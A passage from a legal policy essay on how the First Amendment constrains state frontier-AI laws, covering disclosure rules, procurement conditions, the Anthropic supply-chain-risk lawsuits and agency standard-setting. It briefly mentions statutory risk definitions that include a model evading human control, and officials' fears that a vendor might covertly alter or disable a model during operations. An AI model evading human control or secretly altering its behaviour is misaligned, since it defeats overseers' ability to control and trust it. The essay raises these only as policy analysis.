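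SB 53 is about what a company's product might do to other people, whereas SB 261 was about what a changing climate, and people's reactions to it, might do to a company. SB 53's disclosures are therefore closer to a car maker's report on its crash tests, and to the safety warnings that the Supreme Court said it was not questioning in *NIFLA*.

The developer also has most of the information it needs. It can measure how much its model would help a terrorist, even though it cannot know whether a particular terrorist will use it. The bakery, by contrast, cannot measure a farm's emissions from its own offices. The state could not easily make its own estimate instead of relying on the developer's report, because officials don't have access to unreleased models.

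California can also argue that SB 53 lets developers decide how to measure danger. SB 261 required companies to report under a framework set by the state, and the court saw the central question as "speculative and contested". Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and reports on the assessments it made under it. The developer does not have to say how society should respond to AI risk.

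A challenger would first point out that the reports required by the children's code also covered risks from a company's own product, yet still received strict scrutiny. The state could respond that those reports made companies decide which lawful speech was harmful, because the feared harm came from what children might read. This distinction works well for a model that breaks into a power company's network, but less well for one that explains how to make a weapon, since that danger also comes from information.

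Developers could also object that the state chose the central concept. The statute defines catastrophic risk, and a developer has to discuss its models in those terms even if it thinks the definition makes little sense. In *X Corp.*, the court objected that companies had to "recast" their practices in the state's language. The part of the definition about a model evading human control is the most vulnerable to this objection, because a developer that agrees with Barthold that such harm is speculative would still have to publish an assessment of it.

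Another weakness is that some of the risks to be disclosed are only loosely linked to a purchase. A hospital choosing a model wants to know whether it might damage the hospital's computers, but its decision has little to do with whether a stranger could use the same model to culture anthrax. The state might argue that the risk matters to investors, since a catastrophe could ruin the developer. In *Sanchez*, the court accepted that kind of reasoning for direct emissions but found it "too attenuated" for supply chains.

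A court could well divide SB 53 as the Ninth Circuit divided the climate laws, upholding requirements to disclose facts and test results while blocking requirements to state an opinion about risk. If strict scrutiny applied to the assessments, the state would have to explain why regulating the danger directly would not work as well. That would be awkward for a legislature that chose disclosure to avoid imposing safety duties. A state that already requires testing and security would have to show what the published assessment adds.

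These predictions are mainly about the Ninth Circuit. Challenges to the New York and Illinois laws would probably go to other appeals courts, which may take a broader view of *Zauderer*.

### Asking for policies and results

Legislators can reduce the risk by requiring developers to disclose documents and results that already exist. A developer can publish its testing policy without defending it, and it can report a score without saying whether the score is cause for concern. For example, it might report that a model completed 14 of the 20 steps in a simulated attack on a hospital network. A law would be much harder to defend if it required a judgment such as "This model poses a moderate risk to society."

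The Ninth Circuit gave similar examples in *X Corp.*, although it did not promise to uphold such laws. It said a law might require platforms to disclose whether they moderated certain kinds of posts without having to define those kinds, or to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals.

Limiting a disclosure law to existing policies will not protect it from a First Amendment challenge if the subject is divisive. California defended its law in *X Corp.* by pointing out that a platform without a hate speech policy did not have to create one. The court replied that a political opinion does not become commercial speech just because a company has written it down. Drafters should therefore ask about subjects such as weight security and test methods, and avoid subjects such as bias or misinformation.

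Requiring companies to disclose only the tests they have run also creates a practical problem, because a company can avoid disclosure by not testing. The sample bill does not have this problem because it already requires testing.

Critics may object that a bare score can mislead readers. A model could fail a simulated attack because the testers set up the test badly, and few readers would know. The law can let a developer add any explanation, since voluntary comments are not compelled speech. It could also require the developer to describe the test method, which is still a factual disclosure.

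### Letting developers write their own framework

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework and penalizes the company for not following it. One legal advantage is that the company chooses the words, so the state does not dictate its message. Another is that when a company breaks its promises, the state can base its case on what the company failed to do. For example, if the framework says that two people must approve every copy of the model weights, an investigator can check whether they did.

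States can already punish a shop that advertises a money-back guarantee and refuses refunds, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It is harder to prove that a developer lied about a prediction, because the developer may have honestly expected no accident and turned out to be wrong. SB 53 addresses this problem by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith.

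A developer can write a weak framework and comply with it perfectly. A legislature can respond by listing topics that the framework must cover, as California did, but each additional topic makes the framework more like the fill-in-the-blanks reports in *X Corp.* and SB 261. A practical topic such as "how we protect model weights" carries less risk than "how we balance innovation against safety", which prompts the company to take a side in a policy debate.

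A legislature can also set minimum standards through process duties. The sample bill requires reasonable security regardless of what the company's published policy says, so the commitments in that policy add to the minimum.

### Sending sensitive reports to the government

Some information is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help a terrorist, and a description of security weaknesses could help a thief. Under SB 53, incident reports and assessments of internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services. The law also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve that reduces the risk of a Fifth Amendment claim.

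Confidential reporting should also make a law easier to defend under the First Amendment. The company does not have to deliver the state's message to its customers, and critics cannot use the report to pressure it into changing its models. Governments also collect much of their information this way, including tax returns and records of workplace injuries. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the agency was the only audience.

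But the First Amendment still applies to confidential reports. The risk reports required by the children's code were confidential, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because the code made businesses write down their opinions. It cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. California had promised to keep the names private but had accidentally posted many donor records online. A state that wants confidential AI reports should therefore write protections into the statute, including an exemption from public records requests and limits on who can read the reports.

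Keeping reports confidential reduces safety because outside researchers cannot check them, and an office with few technical staff may not notice that a test was badly designed. A law can limit this harm by requiring developers to publish the ordinary results and keeping only the dangerous details private.

### A disclosure clause for the sample bill

A legislator who wanted the sample bill to inform the public might begin with this:

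> A developer shall publish a yearly assessment of the risk that anyone will use its models to cause mass casualties, and explain why that risk is acceptable.

This clause combines the features that failed in *Sanchez*. The phrase "the risk that anyone will use" requires the company to predict what third parties will do. "Explain why that risk is acceptable" requires the company to take a position on how much danger society should tolerate, and presupposes that the company thinks there is a risk worth explaining.

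A safer version could read:

> (a) A developer shall adopt, publish and follow a written policy, in its own words, for testing and securing its models.
>
> (b) When a developer offers a model to the public, it shall publish the date, method and result of each test this act requires, and state whether anyone outside the company took part.
>
> (c) The developer may withhold from publication any detail that is a trade secret or that would help a person steal a model or cause mass casualties. It shall send those details in confidence to the state's emergency services office.
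>
> (d) A developer that has written an assessment of the risk that its model will cause mass casualties shall send that office a copy in confidence.

Paragraph (a) uses "in its own words" so that the company does not have to adopt the state's views. "Testing and securing" limits the policy to practical subjects. "Follow" lets the attorney general enforce compliance with the policy as well as its publication. A company that finds its policy unworkable can publish a new one without giving reasons.

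Paragraph (b) requires developers to disclose facts about their own work, much as Scope 1 reporting covers a company's direct emissions. The list is complete, so a judge can see from the text where the state's power ends. The paragraph also ties each disclosure to a particular model the developer offers, which helps the state argue that the disclosure is commercial speech.

Paragraph (c) keeps dangerous details from the public but not from the state. The reports go to the emergency services office instead of the attorney general, who enforces the law, and a company may be more candid with an office that cannot sue it.

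Paragraph (d) carries the most risk because it covers predictions. Requiring a copy of an existing document is easier to defend than ordering a company to form an opinion, although *X Corp.* shows that such a requirement may still fail. The paragraph also gives a cautious company a reason to stop writing assessments. The legislature could remove that incentive by making every developer write one, but that would compel predictions, and a similar requirement failed in *Sanchez*.

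## Attaching safety conditions to government contracts and funding

The duties in the sample bill apply to developers whether or not they seek state contracts or funding. But a government that buys AI, or pays for its development, can make safety practices a condition of the deal. For example, a state tax office can refuse to buy a chatbot until it has seen the test results.

The legal argument for this approach is that courts give a government more freedom as a customer than as a lawmaker, since a company that dislikes the terms can sell to somebody else. The practical argument is that an agency with no power to order a developer to hand over a model can still ask to test the model before buying it, and can decline to buy if the developer refuses.

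In 2024, Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis proposed the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required federal agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it and to include terms on safety, security and incident reporting in the contract. The bill did not pass that Congress, but some purchasing rules already impose similar requirements. Cloud services, including AI models, generally need a security authorization before federal agencies can use them. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. California's 2024 purchasing guidelines require state departments to assess the risks of a generative AI product before they sign a contract. These rules mostly guard against leaked data and bad decisions, but the same contracts could also require testing whether a model helps people build weapons that cause mass casualties.

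Governments could also attach safety conditions to grants and subsidies. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. California could require anyone who trains a model on the cluster to test that model for dangerous capabilities.

### What a government may ask in return

A government cannot use a benefit to make people give up their constitutional rights, even if it did not have to offer the benefit. Lawyers call a requirement that does this an unconstitutional condition. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a public college in Texas declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had criticized its governing board. The Supreme Court held that he could bring a free-speech claim even if he had no right to the job.

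The government can still decide what its money is for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, a rule that barred projects funded by federal family-planning grants from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court reasoned that the government was only insisting that its money be spent on the purpose it had chosen. A clinic could still offer abortion advice through a separate program with separate funds.

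In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a law requiring public libraries that took federal money for internet access to install pornography filters, though the filters also blocked many lawful pages. Four justices stressed that Congress may set terms for its own subsidies and that a library could turn the money down. The two who supplied the deciding votes relied on adults being able to ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn off the filter. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a library taking a discount for a single computer had to filter all its computers.

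In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools wanted to keep out military recruiters because the military excluded openly gay people. Under federal law, their universities would lose funding unless the schools gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court upheld the law 8–0. It said the law governed what schools had to do, not what they could say, and that they remained free to criticize the military. It added that Congress could have required access directly, so it could also make access a condition of funding.

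In *Agency for International Development v. AOSI* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, 6–2, a condition on federal funding for groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress had required the groups to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which some feared would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court reasoned that a group cannot hold one belief while spending federal money and another in the rest of its work.

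As a working rule, these cases allow a condition to define what the government is paying for, but not to control the recipient's speech outside the funded program. The Court admitted in *AOSI* that the line is not always clear, because a government can describe its program broadly enough to cover almost anything. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants. Under the ban, a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not broadcast an editorial even with its own money.

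The First Amendment also limits the conditions a government can place on speech within a program it funds. In 2001, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded legal-aid lawyers from challenging welfare laws, because it distorted the work the lawyers were funded to do. A state that pays independent researchers to study AI risk would therefore be unwise to forbid them to criticize its safety laws in their papers.

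### Four contract clauses

Suppose a state is buying a model for its public hospitals and considers these terms:

> 1. The state may test the model it buys before using it.
> 2. The vendor shall guard against theft of the weights of the model the state uses.
> 3. The vendor shall apply the same safeguards to every customer.
> 4. The vendor shall publicly endorse the state's AI safety pledge.

The first clause is the safest because it only helps the state decide what to buy. The state can judge the model's answers when it buys, so a state hospital may reject a chatbot that explains how to make nerve agents, just as it may reject a bad textbook. The original sample bill would probably face strict scrutiny as a law for every developer, but it would be an ordinary specification in a hospital's contract.

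The second clause is nearly as safe. It concerns conduct, and under *FAIR* a state may condition funding on anything it could require directly. The clause may also protect people outside the hospital. If the vendor sells the same model to everyone, there is only one set of weights to steal, so securing it for the state also protects the public. That benefit shrinks if the vendor builds a separate version for government customers and secures only that one.

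Whether the third clause is constitutional depends on what "safeguards" means. If it means locks, passwords and safety tests, the state can again rely on *FAIR*. If it means the topics a model refuses to discuss, the clause covers conversations between the vendor and private customers, which the state is not paying for. The vendor would compare itself to the radio station barred from editorializing with its own money. The state could cite the library case, where the filtering condition also covered computers the government had not subsidized. But those libraries were public institutions, and their adult users could get the filter removed. If a court agreed with Salib that outputs are nobody's protected speech, most of this problem would disappear.

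Federal law can also limit the conditions a state puts in its contracts. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The Court said Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had already regulated, not to get better goods. If Congress overrides state AI laws, a clause that covers every customer would be much easier to attack on this ground than one that covers only the hospital's own model.

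The fourth clause would almost certainly fail under *AOSI*, because it makes the company state the government's opinion as its own. It would also do little for safety. A state that wants companies to follow the practices in its pledge can require them in the contract and publish the pledge in its own name.

### Anthropic's lawsuit over its safety limits

In the most important AI purchasing case so far, the government wanted fewer restrictions. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*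 (2026), the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million with those two limits in place.

That fall, the department asked Anthropic to accept a new term permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also published a long essay and gave a newspaper interview arguing for limits.

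On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei published his refusal on February 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company supplying boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

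Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Michael also complained that the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Anthropic sued on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment on the First Amendment claim because the undisputed facts entitled it to win without a trial.

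### How the judge found retaliation

To prove retaliation in the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff must show that:

- it engaged in activity the First Amendment protects
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing
- the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

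The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei was speaking publicly about how the government should use AI, and because the Supreme Court had allowed a First Amendment claim over government pressure on business relationships in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The parties did not dispute the second element. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

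Lin relied heavily on the officials' writing as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's public statements among his reasons for distrusting it. Officials had also announced the punishment on social media before making the findings the statute requires.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term silently, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, which suggested to her that accepting the term would not have protected the company. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close".

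The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or a customer. The test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which an Illinois school board fired a teacher over a letter to a newspaper criticizing the board's handling of money. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in speaking as a citizent against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for him. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this balancing test to independent contractors. The contractor in that case, Keen Umbehr, hauled trash for a Kansas county and lost his contract after he criticized the commissioners.

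Lin held that *Pickering* balancing did not apply, because the government had used its sovereign power, not just its power over its own contracts. A dissatisfied customer can cancel its contract, but it cannot tell its other suppliers to stop dealing with the company. The president's ban also covered agencies that had no contract dispute with Anthropic. Lin also thought that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic to influence other companies, as a regulator would. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts.

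She then applied the balancing test anyway and reached the same result. The government had a legitimate interest in national security but had shown no evidence that such broad measures were necessary. Its own conduct was also inconsistent with its fears. Hegseth had talked of forcing Anthropic to supply Claude because the model was essential, and after the designation the government kept discussing work with the company on Mythos, a newer model.

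Lin accepted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her March injunction had not required it to use Claude or stopped it from moving to a competitor. If the department had replaced Claude because it wanted different terms, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case. But under *Umbehr*, a government can violate the First Amendment by ending a contract to silence a critic, even if it could have ended the contract for almost any other reason.

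Critics think Lin gave the military too little leeway. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government in Anthropic's second case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin underestimated the uncertainty created by a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth's determination rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the second one in the D.C. Circuit. That court ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's advocacy.

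The statute before the D.C. Circuit is broader than the one before Lin, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. It covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but held that the broader one does not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it could not switch off a model the military was already using. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version in training and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

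The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to explain by the difference in statutes. Both judges relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's point that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department had given it a contract and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. He concluded that the refusal must have been the cause. Lin pointed out that the usage limits were also old, and concluded that the cause must have been the publicity.

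The situation changed in late February when Anthropic refused in public, which was both a business decision and speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) noted in March that a company's refusal to take part in something is not automatically speech, but added that the officials, in their insults, came close to admitting that they objected partly to what Anthropic expressed. Katsas gave the insults little weight, saying that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether executive action is lawful. The measures before Lin also went further, because they included the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

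Judge Karen Henderson dissented on statutory grounds and did not reach the First Amendment claim. She thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defense against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

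Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the second statute remains in effect unless a court rules otherwise.

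Both decisions support a government's refusal to buy without a safety term it needs. They disagree about what else the government may do to a company that rejects the term. A state that wants a dependable law should assume that Lin is right and limit the consequence to losing the contract.

### The same power with opposite aims

A government can use its purchasing power to pursue whatever goals it currently has. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models developed to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favor. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract over a violation of these principles that the vendor did not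 fix.

The budget office issued implementing rules in December 2025 that rely largely on paperwork. A vendor supplies documents such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and gives users a way to report outputs that break the principles. The office told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

If Congress imposed the same principles on every chatbot, a court would probably see the law as favoring one side of a political argument. The order is much easier to defend as a purchasing rule, because the government is choosing tools for its own employees. Its weak point is the word "developed", because a company that trains a single model for all its customers may find it cheaper to change that model than to build a federal version. The public would then get the government's preferred answers too. The company could argue that the order is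 unconstitutional for the same reason as the funding condition in *AOSI*. The government could answer that the company is free to sell a different version to everyone else, as Anthropic did when it built Claude Gov for national security users.

If safety advocates persuade courts to give public buyers more freedom to set conditions, they also help officials who want safeguards removed. Hegseth's "any lawful use" term is a purchasing condition, about as closely tied to the product as a state's demand for a safety test. The two kinds of condition can also conflict. If a state required a vendor to apply the same limits on use to every customer, a vendor that kept a limit on autonomous weapons could not accept the department's term and would have to choose between the two buyers.

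### Purchasing terms for the sample bill

A cautious legislature could add this to the sample bill:

> (a) A state agency may buy the use of an AI model only if the developer agrees to let the state test each version before using it and to protect that version's weights from theft.
>
> (b) An agency may decline or end a contract because a developer refuses or breaks these terms, but not because of what the developer says about them. A refusal does not bar the developer from other state contracts or from working with the state's contractors.

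Paragraph (a) uses the first two of the four hospital clauses. It names "the model's developer" because governments often buy models through another company. The Department of War, for example, got Claude through Anthropic's partners, and a clause that bound only the partner would not cover the weights on Anthropic's own computers. The paragraph covers "each version" because vendors replace their models regularly, and a test of last year's model may reveal little about the next one.

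Paragraph (b) keeps the state in the role of a customer. Its first sentence mostly repeats what *Umbehr* already requires, but it reminds officials to write down a reason related to the product before they announce anything. The second sentence rules out the kind of boycott that Hegseth announced. It also weakens the state's bargaining position, which some legislators will dislike.

### When the vendor says no

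A purchasing condition is legally strong because vendors are free to refuse it, but that freedom is also its main weakness as a safety measure. A developer that never sells to the state has no duties under paragraph (a). Neither does one that releases its weights for anyone to download, unless a state agency pays to use that model. A contract for one product also doesn't cover models the company uses only internally, whereas SB 53 does.

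The Anthropic dispute gives a rough idea of how much pressure a contract can exert. The company was willing to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to keep two restrictions, and few states could offer a single developer more than that. Anthropic feared losing billions in 2026, but that larger loss depended on measures that also drove away defense contractors and other customers. Lin held that those measures went beyond a buyer's powers.

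Government buyers can lawfully put more pressure on developers by acting together. If twenty states and their universities used the same testing and security terms, a developer would lose more business by refusing them, and would have one set of terms to meet instead of twenty. Each state would still be deciding only what to buy. Even then, the terms would work best on companies that want public customers and have a reputation to protect, and these may not be the developers that most need oversight.

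## Leaving the technical standards to an agency

A purchasing condition reaches only companies that want the contract, so a state that wants to regulate every large developer still needs a law. The sample bill uses phrases like "reasonable measures" and "safeguards that further testing shows to be effective", and a judge would have to decide what they mean for a model that does not exist yet. The legislature could instead set a goal and tell an agency to write the technical standards. Congress did this for aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides how much load a wing must bear.

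In June 2026 Anthropic proposed something similar for AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes it as an aviation-style testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail the tests. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had proposed an evaluator without that power.

### What a short statute gains

A company that sues before a law takes effect has to challenge the law's text. If the statute only tells an agency to set standards for testing whether models can cause mass casualties, the text contains no test questions or forbidden answers to challenge. Courts usually decline to rule on regulations that don't exist yet. If a judge later strikes down one standard, the agency can rewrite it while the others stay in force.

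Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to the important ones, so a court can read expert reasons for the final rule. Agencies can also revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require yearly reviews of the rules for developers' safety frameworks.

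A regulation is still law, and an agency may not forbid speech that the legislature could not. An agency can also undermine a valid statute by applying it badly. Lawfare's defense of SB 1047 conceded that the bill might have failed in practice if California's regulators had rejected every developer's safety certification without reading it.

### When approval becomes a license to speak

Giving an agency power to approve models before release creates the largest new risk, because a court could treat the approval requirement as a prior restraint. A prior restraint requires official permission to speak or forbids speech in advance. Courts distrust prior restraints more than penalties after the fact because the public never gets to judge the blocked speech.

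A court order can be a prior restraint too. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

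Three Supreme Court cases show what a licensing law needs:

- ***Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).** Maryland required theaters to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without asking, although the state agreed that it would have approved the film. The Court reversed his conviction. It held that the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and that the court must decide promptly.
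- ***City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988).** An Ohio city let its mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks on public property, on any terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The Court ruled 4–3 that a newspaper could challenge the ordinance without first applying, because publishers who depend on an official's goodwill may soften their coverage.
- ***Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002).** Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people. The Court unanimously upheld the rule and did not require the *Freedman* procedures, because officials were managing the use of the parks, not judging messages. The ordinance listed 13 grounds for refusal, required a decision within 28 days and let applicants go to court.

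An AI approval law could fall under any of these cases. An inspector who checks only whether a developer has secured its model's weights is not judging expression. *Lakewood* distinguished permits for newspaper racks from building permits, which officials can rarely use to censor. But if officials read a model's answers about anthrax before deciding whether the public may use it, a challenger will compare them to Maryland's film censors. A court that accepted Salib's view of outputs would reject the comparison. A drafter should still include the safeguards *Freedman* requires, because they are a much smaller burden than having the law struck down.

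In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that an export license requirement for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, that he needed a license to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials had almost unlimited discretion over licenses, and courts could not review a refusal. The rules set a 90-day limit for most decisions, but none for applications referred to the president.

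The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court never issued a new decision. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, although its reasoning shows how judges might apply *Freedman* to a licensing agency. The panel also said that much software is not expressive, which would help a state defending a rule about model weights.

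### Vague goals

The Constitution requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, especially when they affect speech, and a statute can be too short to do so. An agency can create the same problem by changing its interpretation. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two television networks because the Federal Communications Commission had announced its stricter policy on brief nudity and single expletives only after the broadcasts.

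Agency standards can also cure vagueness. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld an Illinois village's licensing rule for shops selling drug paraphernalia and noted that administrative regulations often clarify an uncertain standard. To benefit from this, a drafter can delay penalties until the agency has published its standards.

The FRONTIER Act partly does this. The agency's framework rules are due 180 days after enactment, and large developers have at least a year to publish their frameworks. But the developers' deadline applies even if the agency misses its own. The bill also requires the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators to assess whether safeguards are "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for comparing a better cancer drug with a small chance of a pandemic, so two honest evaluators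 could reach opposite conclusions. If outputs are speech, a challenger could also argue that the government is weighing the social value of speech against its harms. The Supreme Court rejected that approach as a general test for First Amendment protection in *United States v. Stevens* (2010).

A ruling for xAI on its vagueness claim could defeat California's training-data law, but it would probably threaten other transparency laws less than a broad First Amendment ruling would, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

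### How much power Congress can hand over

Federal agencies also face limits unrelated to speech. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Supreme Court added that Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term. A bill should therefore say expressly that the agency decides which tests are adequate.

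The major questions doctrine also requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for a decision of great economic and political importance. The Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) against the EPA, which had relied on a general provision of the Clean Air Act to push the country's power supply away from coal. Taking a leading AI model off the market could be that important, so a federal bill should expressly grant the power. The FRONTIER Act does this by authorizing orders that suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

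*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) makes it difficult to argue, as some critics do, that Congress cannot delegate such choices at all. The Court voted 6–3 to uphold a program in which the communications agency sets the fees that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because Congress had given the agency a policy to follow and limits on its power. A private company estimated how much money the program needed, but the agency kept the final decision. Drafters who want private evaluators to check AI models can copy that arrangement. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides what to do.

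States have their own rules on delegation, and a law that meets the delegation rules must still satisfy the First Amendment. A phrase like "the public interest" may be enough guidance for an agency that sets fees, but not for one that licenses speech. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court reversed a civil rights leader's conviction for marching without a permit, because the city could refuse permits on grounds as loose as "public welfare". The Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for such permits.

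### Pressure without an order

An agency can influence a developer without using any formal power. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it in order to punish or suppress speech.

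A regulator that writes AI standards would have many chances to make such threats. It could hint that an audit would go better if a company's chatbot stopped criticizing the governor. Voluntary programs carry this risk too. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Such a review stays voluntary only if the government doesn't quietly penalize companies that refuse it. A statute can help by requiring the agency to put its requests to developers in writing and limit them to the risks the law covers.

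New York should take particular care because its RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, puts the state's new AI office in the department that Vullo once ran.

### Five ways to divide the work

Legislators have given agencies very different amounts of power over frontier models.

| Law or bill | What the agency does | Who can block a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Updates coverage, sets audit rules and issues safety guidance, with approval from a Board of Frontier Models | A court, if the attorney general sues |
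| SB 53 (California, in force) | Recommends changes to the legislature | No one under the act |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from 2027) | Makes rules to carry out the act and reports yearly | No one under the act |
| FRONTIER Act (in the US House) | Sets minimum requirements for frameworks and licenses evaluators | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Registers evaluators but cannot set standards for them | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions |

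SB 1047's board would have had nine members, including experts on weapons and AI safety and people from industry and the open-source community. The governor would have chosen five, subject to state senate approval, and leaders of the two legislative chambers would have chosen the other four. Neither the board nor the agency it oversaw could have blocked a model's release, which made the bill hard to describe as a licensing scheme. But officials could have changed which models the bill covered.

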